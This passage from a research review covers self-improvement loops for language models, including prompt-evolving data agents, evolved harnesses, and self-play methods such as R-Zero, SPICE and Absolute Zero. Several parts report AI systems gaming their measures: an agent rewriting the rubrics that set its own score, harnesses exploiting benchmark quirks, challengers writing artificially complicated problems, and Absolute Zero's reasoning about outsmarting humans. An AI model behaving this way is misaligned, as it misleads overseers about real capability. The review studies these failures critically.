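Neither text explains the difference. The April sessions probably had a shorter time limit, and a session probably counted as a failure if it ran out of time before finding an acceptable question. If so, extra time alone raised the original prompt's score by 49 points, more than the edits did under either limit. The edits would have helped mainly by getting the agent to an acceptable question sooner, which saves computing power but matters less when the agent has time to keep trying.

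### What the score leaves out

Kulikov and colleagues trained students only on data that the agent wrote with fixed prompts, not on data from the optimized agent. The paper's claim of an "even larger performance uplift" from the outer loop therefore refers to the share of questions that separate the two solvers. They did not test whether those questions teach a student more.

Two of the changes could make the data worse for training. The inner loop already produced some questions that depend on particular experimental numbers, which can reward memory more than reasoning, and the instruction to test paper-specific knowledge encourages more questions of this kind.

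Removing negative criteria carries a different risk. If a rubric only adds points, a student can raise its score by including more material, right or wrong, as the medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues did. The outer loop cannot detect this problem, because its score depends only on how the two untrained solvers perform.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

The agent and the solvers produce different text each time, so the same prompt's score varies from test to test. Suppose a prompt's true success rate is 70% and a test produces one question for each of the 25 validation papers. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9 percentage points. Now suppose the population contains 16 prompts that are all equally good. On average, the highest of 16 normally distributed scores is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt would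 get about 86%, which is 16 points above its true rate, by luck alone.

The same noise affects the acceptance rule. Under these assumptions, an edit with no real effect has about a 44% chance of scoring higher than its parent. The loop accepted 54% of its edits, so many of the 126 it accepted may have had no real effect.

Retesting reduces the problem. Whenever the loop picks an accepted prompt as a parent, it tests that prompt again and averages all its scores. After four tests the standard deviation is half as large, and the best of 16 equally good prompts would appear to score about 78% instead of 86%. The selection rule also directs most of the retesting to the high scorers, where luck distorts the results most. A good prompt with an unlucky first score is retested less often, so it has fewer chances to recover.

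An edit that happens to suit these 25 papers will keep its high score however many times the loop repeats the test and averages the results. With 100 independent samples per prompt, the standard error of the 17.5-point improvement would be about 6 points, so chance in the final measurement is unlikely to explain all of it. But Kulikov and colleagues report no test on papers not used in the search, so the size of the gain on new papers is uncertain.

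Hu and Tang (2026) measured this kind of inflation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, and compared the scores that guided the search with accuracy on 600 held-out items. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the instruction they would replace. When a loop reused the same 16 items for every decision, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

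Over whole runs, none of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. To report the gain honestly, they recommend scoring the first and final instructions on items that the search never used. With 64 such items, the average bias disappears, although a single estimate of the gain is still off by about 6 points.

### Autoresearch and Meta-Harness

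Kulikov and colleagues name two inspirations for their outer loop. The first is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes how an agent edits a file of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, measures how well the model predicts validation text, and keeps or reverts the change. The agent can run about 100 of these experiments overnight. In his announcement, quoted by Garry's List, Karpathy already raised the idea of comparing different prompts and agents by the progress they make.

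The agent in autoresearch may not change the code that loads the data or evaluates the model (techntrek, 2026). Autodata's agent, by contrast, writes the questions and rubrics that determine its own score, so an edit can raise the score by changing how it is measured. Dropping the negative criteria was partly an edit of this kind.

The second model is *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a method for searching over harness code. It gives a coding agent a folder with the code, scores and full execution records of every earlier candidate. The agent decides what to read and what to change, with no formula for choosing which earlier candidate to build on. In the most demanding experiment, the agent read a median of 82 files per iteration.

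In a text classification task, the best harness reached 56.7% on the tasks used for the search when the agent had access to the full records, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and written summaries. Autodata's diagnosing model reads full exchanges from the current iteration but only summaries of earlier ones, so it may be losing useful information.

Lee and colleagues tested the classification harness on held-out data, where it scored 48.6% against 40.9% for the best existing design. For Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, they searched for a harness and tested it on the same tasks, arguing that a split would leave too few to guide the search. They checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks. The harness passed 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses from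 which the search had started.

### Do evolved harnesses work on new tasks?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) questioned such results in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* because they lacked a comparison with equal computing power and used the same tasks for search and testing. They studied a related system, AHE, on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. Without access to the tasks' tests, three models averaged 68.2% with the starting harness and 67.4% with an evolved one. Letting each model make five independent attempts with the starting harness and choose its own best gave 72.3%. When the researchers evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34, the average was 63.2% before and after evolution.

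They did find large gains in long, unfamiliar games. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 from 43.3 to 77.5. On that benchmark, the agent adapted to one game at a time and received detailed feedback throughout.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-Harness and two other systems. They gave the original harness as much computing power per task as the evolved one, and separately disabled parts of the evolved harness that exploited quirks of the benchmark. Across 21 settings with significant gains, exploiting these quirks explained 54% of the improvement on average, and extra computing power explained 14%. In a simulated household, one evolved harness used a table of where objects are usually found to complete every search task without calling the language model.

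Validation tasks gave only partial protection. Choosing a harness by its validation score improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in 6. On one mathematics benchmark, the same multiple-choice option recurred in the search, validation and test questions, so a harness that always picked it did well on all three. As one countermeasure, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes drawing each training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so that an edit has to work on all of them.

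Autodata validates its results on separate papers, which makes its experiment sounder than one that searches and tests on the same tasks. But the training and validation papers share a judge and a pair of solvers, so an edit that exploits the judge's quirks would succeed on both. Autodata also doesn't test the original prompt with more time than the evolved one gets, although the difference between the April and July figures suggests that time matters a great deal.

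### MASS: training on the improved agent's work

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on their improved agent's output, a step missing from Autodata's outer loop. Their method, MASS, generates trajectories, which are complete records of an agent working through a task. A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks, judges the results and revises the instructions.

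MASS alternates between two stages. In the first, the model writes a text workflow for each task. The workflow divides the task among several copies of the model and specifies their roles, what each must return, and the order in which they work. The model runs the workflow and compares the result with its best so far. It keeps the new workflow if it prefers the new result, then uses its own comments to write the next version.

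In the second stage, the model runs the best workflow 18 times on each task and ranks the results through pairwise comparisons. The top 15 trajectories for each task become training data. Eight research programming tasks produced 119 trajectories after the researchers excluded one that ended early. They also removed the workflow from the prompt before fine-tuning, so that the model would learn to organize its work this way without instructions. The trained model then takes over all three roles for the next cycle.

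On three held-out tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the loop, preferred the model to its original version in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On four public research benchmarks, the final model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token as the original, partly because its output was shorter. On the data science benchmark DSBench, for example, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs.

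Over two cycles, the model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, although it had trained only on task trajectories. Judging its own work could have reinforced its mistakes instead. The search is still noisy because one run and one comparison decide whether a workflow replaces the best so far, and Lee and colleagues saw sharp declines after strong versions. Some of the improvement also seems specific to the training tasks. The first-cycle model won 68.3% of judgments on a set of five tasks that included four used for training, compared with 53.9% on the three held-out tasks.

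## Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE: training the question writer along with the solver

Autodata's outer loop improves the challenger by editing its prompt, without changing the underlying model. The alternative is to train the challenger with reinforcement learning, which changes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The challenger writes questions, the solver attempts each one several times, and the challenger's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver trains on the same questions, so as it improves, the challenger has to write harder ones to keep earning reward. Researchers call this self-play because both roles start from the same model. A learnability reward is one that estimates how much the solver could learn from a question.

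Training the solver also requires an answer to each question. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes it by running a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a majority vote among the solver's attempts. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes it from a document that only the challenger can read.

### Absolute Zero: a program supplies the answers

In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles. Every task consists of a Python program, an input and the output that the program returns. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

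- **Deduction:** The solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. If the program adds up a list and the input is [1, 2, 4], the answer is 7.
- **Abduction:** The solver gets the program and the output and finds an input. Any list that sums to 7 is correct, because the verifier runs the program on whatever the solver proposes.
- **Induction:** The solver gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The verifier also tests it on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

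Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For deduction and abduction, the challenger reads six earlier tasks and writes a program and input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Python runs each new program twice and rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different results. The solver then attempts the task eight times to estimate its pass rate, p, and the challenger's reward is:

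reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, otherwise 1 − p

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong or badly formatted one. Each update trains the model in both roles, and valid new tasks go into the pool of examples for later rounds.

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on existing code and mathematics benchmarks. It raised the average score of the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in their comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems curated by people. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that version. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a finished answer in the expected form.

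The larger gains were in mathematics, although all the training tasks were code. The mathematics average rose by 15.2 points for the coding version and 10.9 for the ordinary one. Overall gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the ordinary 7B model with parts of the system removed. Its average fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when it trained only on deduction tasks, and to 43.8 when the challenger no longer saw earlier tasks. It scored 45.4 when only the solver was trained and the challenger wrote tasks from a prompt. Training the challenger, which distinguishes this method from prompting, thus added just 1.4 points.

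The executor checks answers but not the reasoning that leads to them. When Zhao and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they saw several worrying chains of thought, which they call "uh-oh moments". One described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper doesn't show that such text affected what the model did, and a few examples aren't enough to tell how common it was or whether self-play caused it. But the reward depends only on format and correct answers, so nothing in training would discourage such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems still need human oversight, even though they don't need human-written tasks.

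### R-Zero: the solver votes on its own answers

A code executor can only supply answers to questions that a program can settle. R-Zero, from a Tencent laboratory, removes this requirement. It starts with two copies of one model and asks the challenger for competition-style mathematics problems. Each round has three steps:

1. The solver's weights stay fixed while the challenger trains for five steps with GRPO. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the challenger's reward depends on how many of the answers agree.
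2. The challenger's weights stay fixed while it writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. A question stays in the dataset if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps with GRPO, earning 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

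The main part of the challenger's reward is:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of answers that match the most common one, which can differ greatly from the true pass rate. Suppose the solver gives the right answer four times and the same wrong answer six times. Then p is 0.6 and the challenger receives a reward of 0.8, close to the maximum. The question passes the filter, and the wrong answer becomes its label.

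R-Zero penalizes repetitive questions. It groups questions with similar wording within a batch and lowers each one's reward by its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of one another, each one's reward drops by 0.25.

The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, as measured by Huang and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
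| R-Zero with an untrained challenger | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 53.7 |

Training the challenger added 4.9 points for the smaller model but only 1.6 for the larger one. R-Zero's data was also nearly as useful as human data. The 4B model averaged 50.6 on the same benchmarks after training on an existing set of problems with human-provided answers. Using R-Zero first and then training on the human set gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on the human set alone.

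In the ablations, removing only the repetition penalty lowered the full system's mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing only the agreement filter lowered it from 49.1 to 47.4, and the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter removes questions on which the solver's answers vary widely, many of which are ambiguous or have unreliable labels.

### SPICE: the challenger reads a document that the solver cannot see

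Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, identify two weaknesses in closed systems like R-Zero: mistakes in questions and answers accumulate as the model trains on them, and a challenger that has no knowledge beyond the solver's runs out of ways to challenge it. SPICE uses grounding to address both.

One model again plays both roles. The challenger receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes either a multiple-choice question or a question with a short answer, such as a number or an expression. It takes the answer from the passage. The solver attempts the question eight times without the passage, and a rule-based checker compares its answers with the one the challenger extracted. The challenger's reward is:

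reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p(1 − p)

The quantity v is the variance of the eight results, each scored 0 or 1, and is largest when half are correct. A badly formed question receives a reward of −0.1. The system picks one valid question per document to train the solver, and updates the model in both roles.

One passage used in training gave the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early on, the challenger asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to set up a ratio to find a distance that the passage also stated. In tests on 128 documents, a fixed version of the solver passed 55% of an earlier challenger's questions but only 35% of a later one's. With the challenger fixed instead, the solver's pass rate rose from 55% to 85% as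 it trained.

Liu and colleagues ran the other methods themselves and averaged the results over eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning. In one baseline, the solver was trained on questions from a fixed challenger with 32 billion parameters.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Fixed 32B challenger | 43.0 | 45.6 |
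| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

SPICE's lead over R-Zero may be smaller than it looks. On the seven mathematics tests that both papers used, the 4B scores in Liu and colleagues' table average 50.6 for SPICE and 45.0 for R-Zero, but Huang and colleagues had measured R-Zero at 49.9. The two teams tested in different ways, and the same untrained model scored 72.6 on a set of school word problems in one paper and 87.8 in the other, so the results aren't directly comparable. Also, on OctoThinker-8B, one of the other two models tested, SPICE's score matches the best baseline to the first decimal on seven of the eleven tests, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Narrow margins in this comparison should therefore be read with caution.

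In the ablations, self-play scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Using only mathematical texts gave the best mathematics average, 53.4, but only 29.8 on general reasoning. A general collection gave 44.4 on mathematics and 37.0 on general reasoning. Using both collections gave the best overall score.

The challenger can still misread a document and give a wrong answer, as in Autodata. But the solver's own errors no longer determine the label, as they can when the label comes from a vote.

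### What each reward encourages

The next table applies the three formulas to five values of p, leaving out penalties for repetition or bad format. In R-Zero, p is the share of answers that agree, so it can never be 0.

| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

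Absolute Zero gives its highest reward to a task that the solver passes once in eight attempts, and nothing if the solver never passes, so one lucky success can raise the question writer's reward from 0 to 0.875. R-Zero and SPICE both give their highest reward when the solver passes half its attempts, but SPICE's reward falls more slowly near that point. When the solver passes three of eight attempts, SPICE's reward is still 0.99, while R-Zero's has fallen to 0.75.

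Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for aiming for p = 1/2. They cite earlier work showing that the difference between the probability distributions of the current solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p) divided by a constant. This lower limit is highest at p = 1/2, so such questions guarantee the most room for improvement. But in this argument p is the rate of correct answers, and R-Zero measures only how often the solver's answers agree.

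Liu and colleagues tried several rewards inside SPICE with everything else unchanged. The 4B model averaged 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's own. A simpler rule that gave 1 to any question with mixed results and 0 to the rest scored 41.4. R-Zero itself scored only 39.5 in the same tests, so the documents probably account for more of SPICE's lead over R-Zero than the reward does.

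This comparison may be unfair to Absolute Zero, which designed its reward for a different setting. SPICE compares each answer with other attempts at the same question, as GRPO does, so about a third of questions with a true pass rate of 1/8 give the solver no training signal because every attempt fails. Absolute Zero compares an answer with the average for that type of task across the whole batch, so a failure still provides a training signal. Wrong labels also matter because a solver rarely matches them, which makes the question look hard, and a reward of 1 − p then gives the challenger a high reward. An executor prevents most such errors, but a model reading documents will make some.

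All three papers found that training the challenger was better than leaving it fixed, though the size of the benefit varied. Their baselines don't include an agent that studies its failed questions and tries again, as Autodata's agent does, so it is unknown whether changing the challenger's weights produces better data than giving a fixed model detailed feedback.

### The decay of majority-vote labels

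To measure how often R-Zero's labels were right, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also became harder, as the solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third. The vote becomes less reliable as the challenger finds harder questions.

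Accuracy was lower in a separate check with Google's Gemini model. For the 4B model, accuracy fell from 71.0% in the first round to 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% in the next three. The two checks differ by 14 points in the third round, so the exact level is uncertain, but both show a steady decline.

Wrong labels don't fully explain when the solver stops improving. The 4B model's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5. It was still improving when, by Gemini's count, more than half of its labels were wrong. A 0.6B model peaked in the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that model collapse may be a more basic cause.

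A solver can improve even when half its labels are wrong. Part of the reason may be that training on a vote makes the model give its most common answer more consistently, which raises its score on any test question where that answer is right. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that describes self-improvement as this kind of sharpening. It also cites a study in which accuracy on a single attempt rose while the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar problems fell. Sharpening can't correct the model on questions where its usual answer is wrong.

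Using separate models to write and solve the questions slowed the decline. When Huang and colleagues trained one model to do both, label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.6% by the third round, and the mathematics score peaked after the first round. Absolute Zero and SPICE also use one model for both roles, but their answers come from outside the solver.

Later work keeps R-Zero's basic design and adds other safeguards. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which shows the challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty questions from both human and generated sources. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several versions of the solver and adds a reward for questions on which they disagree. The label is still a vote over all their answers, so a mistake that most of the versions share would become the label.

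### Loss of variety and the limits of many rounds

A challenger can also keep earning reward by repeating a kind of question that has worked before. To discourage this, Absolute Zero shows the challenger earlier tasks and prompts it to write a different one, R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording, and SPICE supplies a new document each time. R-Zero's penalty is the weakest defense because it compares only the words of questions in the same batch. A challenger can avoid it by rephrasing a problem or by returning to the same problem in a later batch.

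*R-Diverse* (2026), which aims to correct this false appearance of variety, compares its method with R-Zero over five rounds. With the 4B model, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to the 42.6 that the untrained model scored in Huang and colleagues' tests. R-Diverse kept improving and reached 52.6. With the 8B model, R-Diverse reached 56.5 and R-Zero ended at 53.1.

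Larger models tend to improve for longer. *Tool-R0* (2026) applies self-play to using software tools and finds that smaller models usually peak around the third round, while the largest was still improving after five. Five rounds are too few to show whether the largest model would eventually peak too.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study that attributes stability to control over which data enters training and a reward anchored in something outside the model. According to the study, training normally collapses if either is missing. R-Zero's reward has no outside anchor. Control over the data matters even when every answer is guaranteed to be correct, because a question with a correct answer can still be useless for training.

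The strongest result over many rounds comes from a system designed to prevent useless questions. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They argue that self-play usually stalls because the challenger learns to exploit its reward by writing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. In their method, the same model acts as solver, challenger and guide. As the guide, it scores each generated problem on its relevance to a set of unsolved target problems and on how clean and natural the problem is.

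With this guidance, the solver took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested would have stopped improving. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion that had four attempts at each. The result shows that self-play can remain productive for far longer than the few rounds it did in R-Zero. It doesn't show that the small model is a better prover in general, because that model had long, focused practice that the large one lacked.

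This success depended on more outside help than R-Zero had. Lean guarantees that an accepted proof is valid, and the target problems give the challenger a direction. But Lean can't determine whether a generated problem is worth solving, so Bailey and colleagues rely on the guide's judgment, which could have blind spots that the challenger learns to exploit over a longer run.

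## Agentic Data Engineering and RSIBench-Data: scoring data by training a model on it

The challengers described so far choose questions by how solvers score on them. Researchers separately measured whether training on those questions improves a student, but they did not give the challenger the result. A more direct method scores each new dataset by how much training on it changes a fixed student's test score. The agent receives this result before it writes the next dataset.

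This test can catch faults that checks on single questions miss, such as a dataset whose questions all exercise the same skill. But each measurement requires a training run and yields only one number for thousands of examples, so the agent has to guess which examples helped.

The score also depends on which model is trained. *CaliMem* (2026) describes agents that choose training data for biology models. Across 55 dataset-model pairs, the same recipe helped one model and harmed another, and fixed recipes did no better on average than a random subset of the same size. Each score came from a single training run, so some of the difference between any two attempts was noise.

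*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed that used an early version of the method. An agent wrote data, a student model trained on it, and the agent received the student's errors before the next round. Students improved by an average of 4.82 percentage points on competition mathematics and 1.80 on programming. The researchers also ran agents that never saw the student's results, a comparison that Autodata lacked. Agents with feedback did better by 3.5 points when the feedback was a plain list of errors, and by 2.05 when it sorted the errors by skill. The lead was 1.08 points when the agent could only decide which skills to divide further and how much data each should get.

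### Agentic Data Engineering: the agent writes the whole pipeline

In DataEnvGym, people had designed the steps that turned errors into data. Luo, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization*, left those steps to the agent. The team, from Zhejiang University and Tencent, asked each agent to write a program that produces a training set. The program calls a teacher, a separate model that writes the examples. The agent's objective is:

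best program = the program P that maximizes score(train(student, data from P))

The teacher is always Qwen3-30B-A3B and the student is always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so differences in the final score come from the agent's program and from chance. Each student specializes in one of three tasks: college science problems, predicting the output of code, or financial reasoning. Answers are scored by fixed rules, with no judge.

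The agent has four operations:

- **Draft:** It plans a way to make the data and writes the program.
- **Debug:** If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and corrects the code.
- **Repair:** If the program runs but too few examples have the right format, the agent fixes the data or generates more. A submission needs at least 1,000 usable examples.
- **Improve:** The agent takes its highest-scoring version so far and revises it, using the student's score and wrong answers.

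After three consecutive failed attempts to debug or repair, the agent starts a new draft. A run lasts up to 12 hours and a full round takes one to two hours, so an agent can complete roughly 6 to 12 rounds.

Luo and colleagues make a quarter of each test's questions public and keep the rest private. The agent sees the student's results only on the public questions, and the reported score comes from the private ones. If an agent fits its data too closely to the public questions, this should show up in the private score.

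### What iteration and seed questions added

The main measure is relative gain, the rise in the student's accuracy divided by its accuracy before training. With GPT-5.2 as the agent and no seed data, the average gain over the three tasks was 40.73% when the agent submitted a single dataset and 57.29% when it could iterate. The underlying accuracies, averaged over two runs, are below.

| Task | Untrained student | Single dataset | With iteration |
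|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 16.7% | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| Code | 21.2% | 28.6% | 31.9% |
| Finance | 39.9% | 60.5% | 60.1% |

Iteration made no difference in finance and the largest difference in science, where the two single-dataset runs scored 15.8% and 29.6% and the two iterated runs scored 25.5% and 31.7%. But most of the gap in science comes from the 15.8% run, whose dataset left the student model slightly worse than it was before training.

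Much of the benefit of iteration may therefore come from avoiding very bad submissions. An agent that makes several datasets and submits the one with the best public score will rarely submit a very bad one, even if it learns nothing from feedback. Luo and colleagues did not compare iteration with writing several datasets independently and keeping the best.

Iteration raised the average gain in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six agents, each with and without seeds. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with seeds, whose average gain fell from 57.97% to 49.50%. This exception is doubtful, because the six accuracies that the appendix lists for Gemini's single datasets are identical to six listed for DeepSeek-V3.1, and they would give a gain of only 43.95%, not 57.97%. On individual tasks, iteration did worse in 7 of 36 cases.

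The seeds were 1,000 questions without answers. Giving them to agents that submitted a single dataset helped more than letting those agents iterate. Seeds raised the results of four of the six by over 30 percentage points, with DeepSeek-V3.1 going from 12.50% to 43.95%. They hardly helped GPT-5.2, whose average rose from 40.73% to 41.36% with a single dataset and fell from 57.29% to 56.01% with iteration. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result, 73.26%, with both seeds and iteration. In finance, the seeds and the test questions came from the same benchmark but did not overlap, so the seeds may have helped there partly by showing the agent what the test looks like.

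In a longer experiment with a 48-hour limit, GPT-5.2's scores rose for the first 8 to 15 rounds and then leveled off. Public and private scores mostly moved together, which is evidence against heavy overfitting to the public questions. The questions and answers became more varied over the rounds, but answer quality improved only slightly.

Luo and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's science data with two human-designed baselines. Data sampled from an existing collection gave a gain of 84.95%, and a pipeline with no source data gave 65.82%. The agent's data gave gains of 93.19% with seeds and 76.76% without. The comparison is biased toward the agent because its figures are for its best submission across all rounds.

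### Faults in the agents' data

Most invalid submissions had too few usable examples. The agents filtered their data strictly but didn't check how much was left or replace what they had removed.

Other datasets passed the format check but still harmed the student. In one science run, the agent's program devoted half the data to five narrow topics, including how the Earth's rotation deflects a projectile and manometer pressure readings. The topics are so specific that the agent probably took them from the student's wrong answers on the public test. The student overfitted to these topics and lost broader competence. In one code run, the agent made new examples by using a simple text pattern to change numbers in existing ones. It ignored what each number did in the program, so the instructions no longer matched the code.

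Training a student on such data exposes the harm, and the rule of keeping the best public score protects the final submission. But a low score doesn't identify the cause, because a narrow choice of topics and a broken example can produce the same drop. The agent has to inspect the data to tell them apart.

### RSIBench-Data: four agents on six benchmarks

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to harder work, including software repair and command-line tasks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The model being trained is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which hasn't had the usual training to follow instructions. The agent submits training examples and chooses settings, such as the learning rate, from an allowed range. A shared service then trains the model with LoRA, which learns a small set of added weights and leaves the original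 weights unchanged. The agent can't change the training code, the test environments or the scoring.

The four agents were Claude Code (Anthropic's coding harness) with Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and Codex (OpenAI's harness) with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. Every agent could use Opus 4.8 to write solutions and records of tool use. Each run was limited to 16 hours and $500 for training and sampling. The table gives the final scores in percent.

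| Benchmark | Base model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

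Training made the model worse in 4 of the 24 settings. Some of the improvements were large, with the largest on SWE-bench Verified. These gains don't necessarily mean that the model got better at programming, because a base model that has never learned to work as an agent can gain a lot from any sound demonstration of how to call tools and submit a result.

No agent was best on every benchmark, and a different agent won each of the three software benchmarks. But Meng and colleagues ran each setting only once. Four of the benchmarks used 100 tasks, a sample size at which the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Sol's lead over the base model on GPQA Diamond is four questions.

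The final scores are also not held-out results, because the agent chose its best checkpoint by its score on the same tasks that the final evaluation used. Repeating the evaluation could still change the score considerably. Sonnet 5's chosen checkpoint for GPQA Diamond scored 64% during selection and 52% in the final evaluation. Across 12 settings in science, mathematics and terminal work, the two scores differed by 3.89 points on average.

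The runs took a median of 6.55 hours and cost a median of $62.51 for training and sampling. The most expensive run cost $363.77. These costs are one reason to judge individual tasks before any training.

### Whether later attempts were better

Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 settings. Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a lower score and 5 ended with the same score. They conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't improve consistently.

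The second result is partly true by definition. If the peak is the best score in the whole run, no later attempt can beat it. The more informative finding is that only one of the 24 runs ended on its best attempt.

If an agent learned nothing and its attempts were equally good on average, the first and last attempts in a run of 4 would each be the best a quarter of the time. Half of the 24 runs had 2 to 4 valid attempts, and the other half had 5 to 15. Ignoring ties, luck alone would make a later attempt beat the first in about 16 to 20 runs and make the last attempt the best in about 4 to 8. In the actual runs, a later attempt beat the first in 14, and the last attempt was the best in 1. Ties would lower both predictions, but the totals still give no sign that agents usually learned from feedback.

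Some individual runs look much more like learning. On AIME, Sonnet 5 scored no higher than 15% in its first eight valid attempts, then 55% on the ninth and 55.8% on the tenth. On SWE-bench Pro, Sol's scores rose from 3% to 9% over a series of revisions, with one drop along the way.

### What the stronger runs did

The stronger runs used checks other than the agent's own opinion of the data. For AIME, agents kept examples where several answers agreed. For software and terminal work, they kept records of attempts that succeeded when executed.

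They also trained the model on behavior that the test required. In the SWE-bench Pro run, Sol noticed that the model had to review and submit its changes as well as write a correct fix. When Sol added artificial examples of finishing a task, the score fell from 8% to 7%. When it used real submissions from successful attempts instead, the score rose to 9%. With 100 tasks, these are differences of only one or two tasks. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where the model scored 39% during selection when trained only on final actions and 8% when trained on every turn. The training settings also changed, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

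More reasoning by the agent may also help. Meng and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench Verified run with Sonnet 5 at its maximum reasoning effort, and the final score rose from 35% to 52%. The agent made one fewer valid attempt, but it built a dataset of 149 records instead of 50 and spent $401.70 instead of $181.70. They ran each effort level only once, so the gain could come from the extra reasoning, the larger dataset or chance.

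### Kimi K2.6 tries to improve itself

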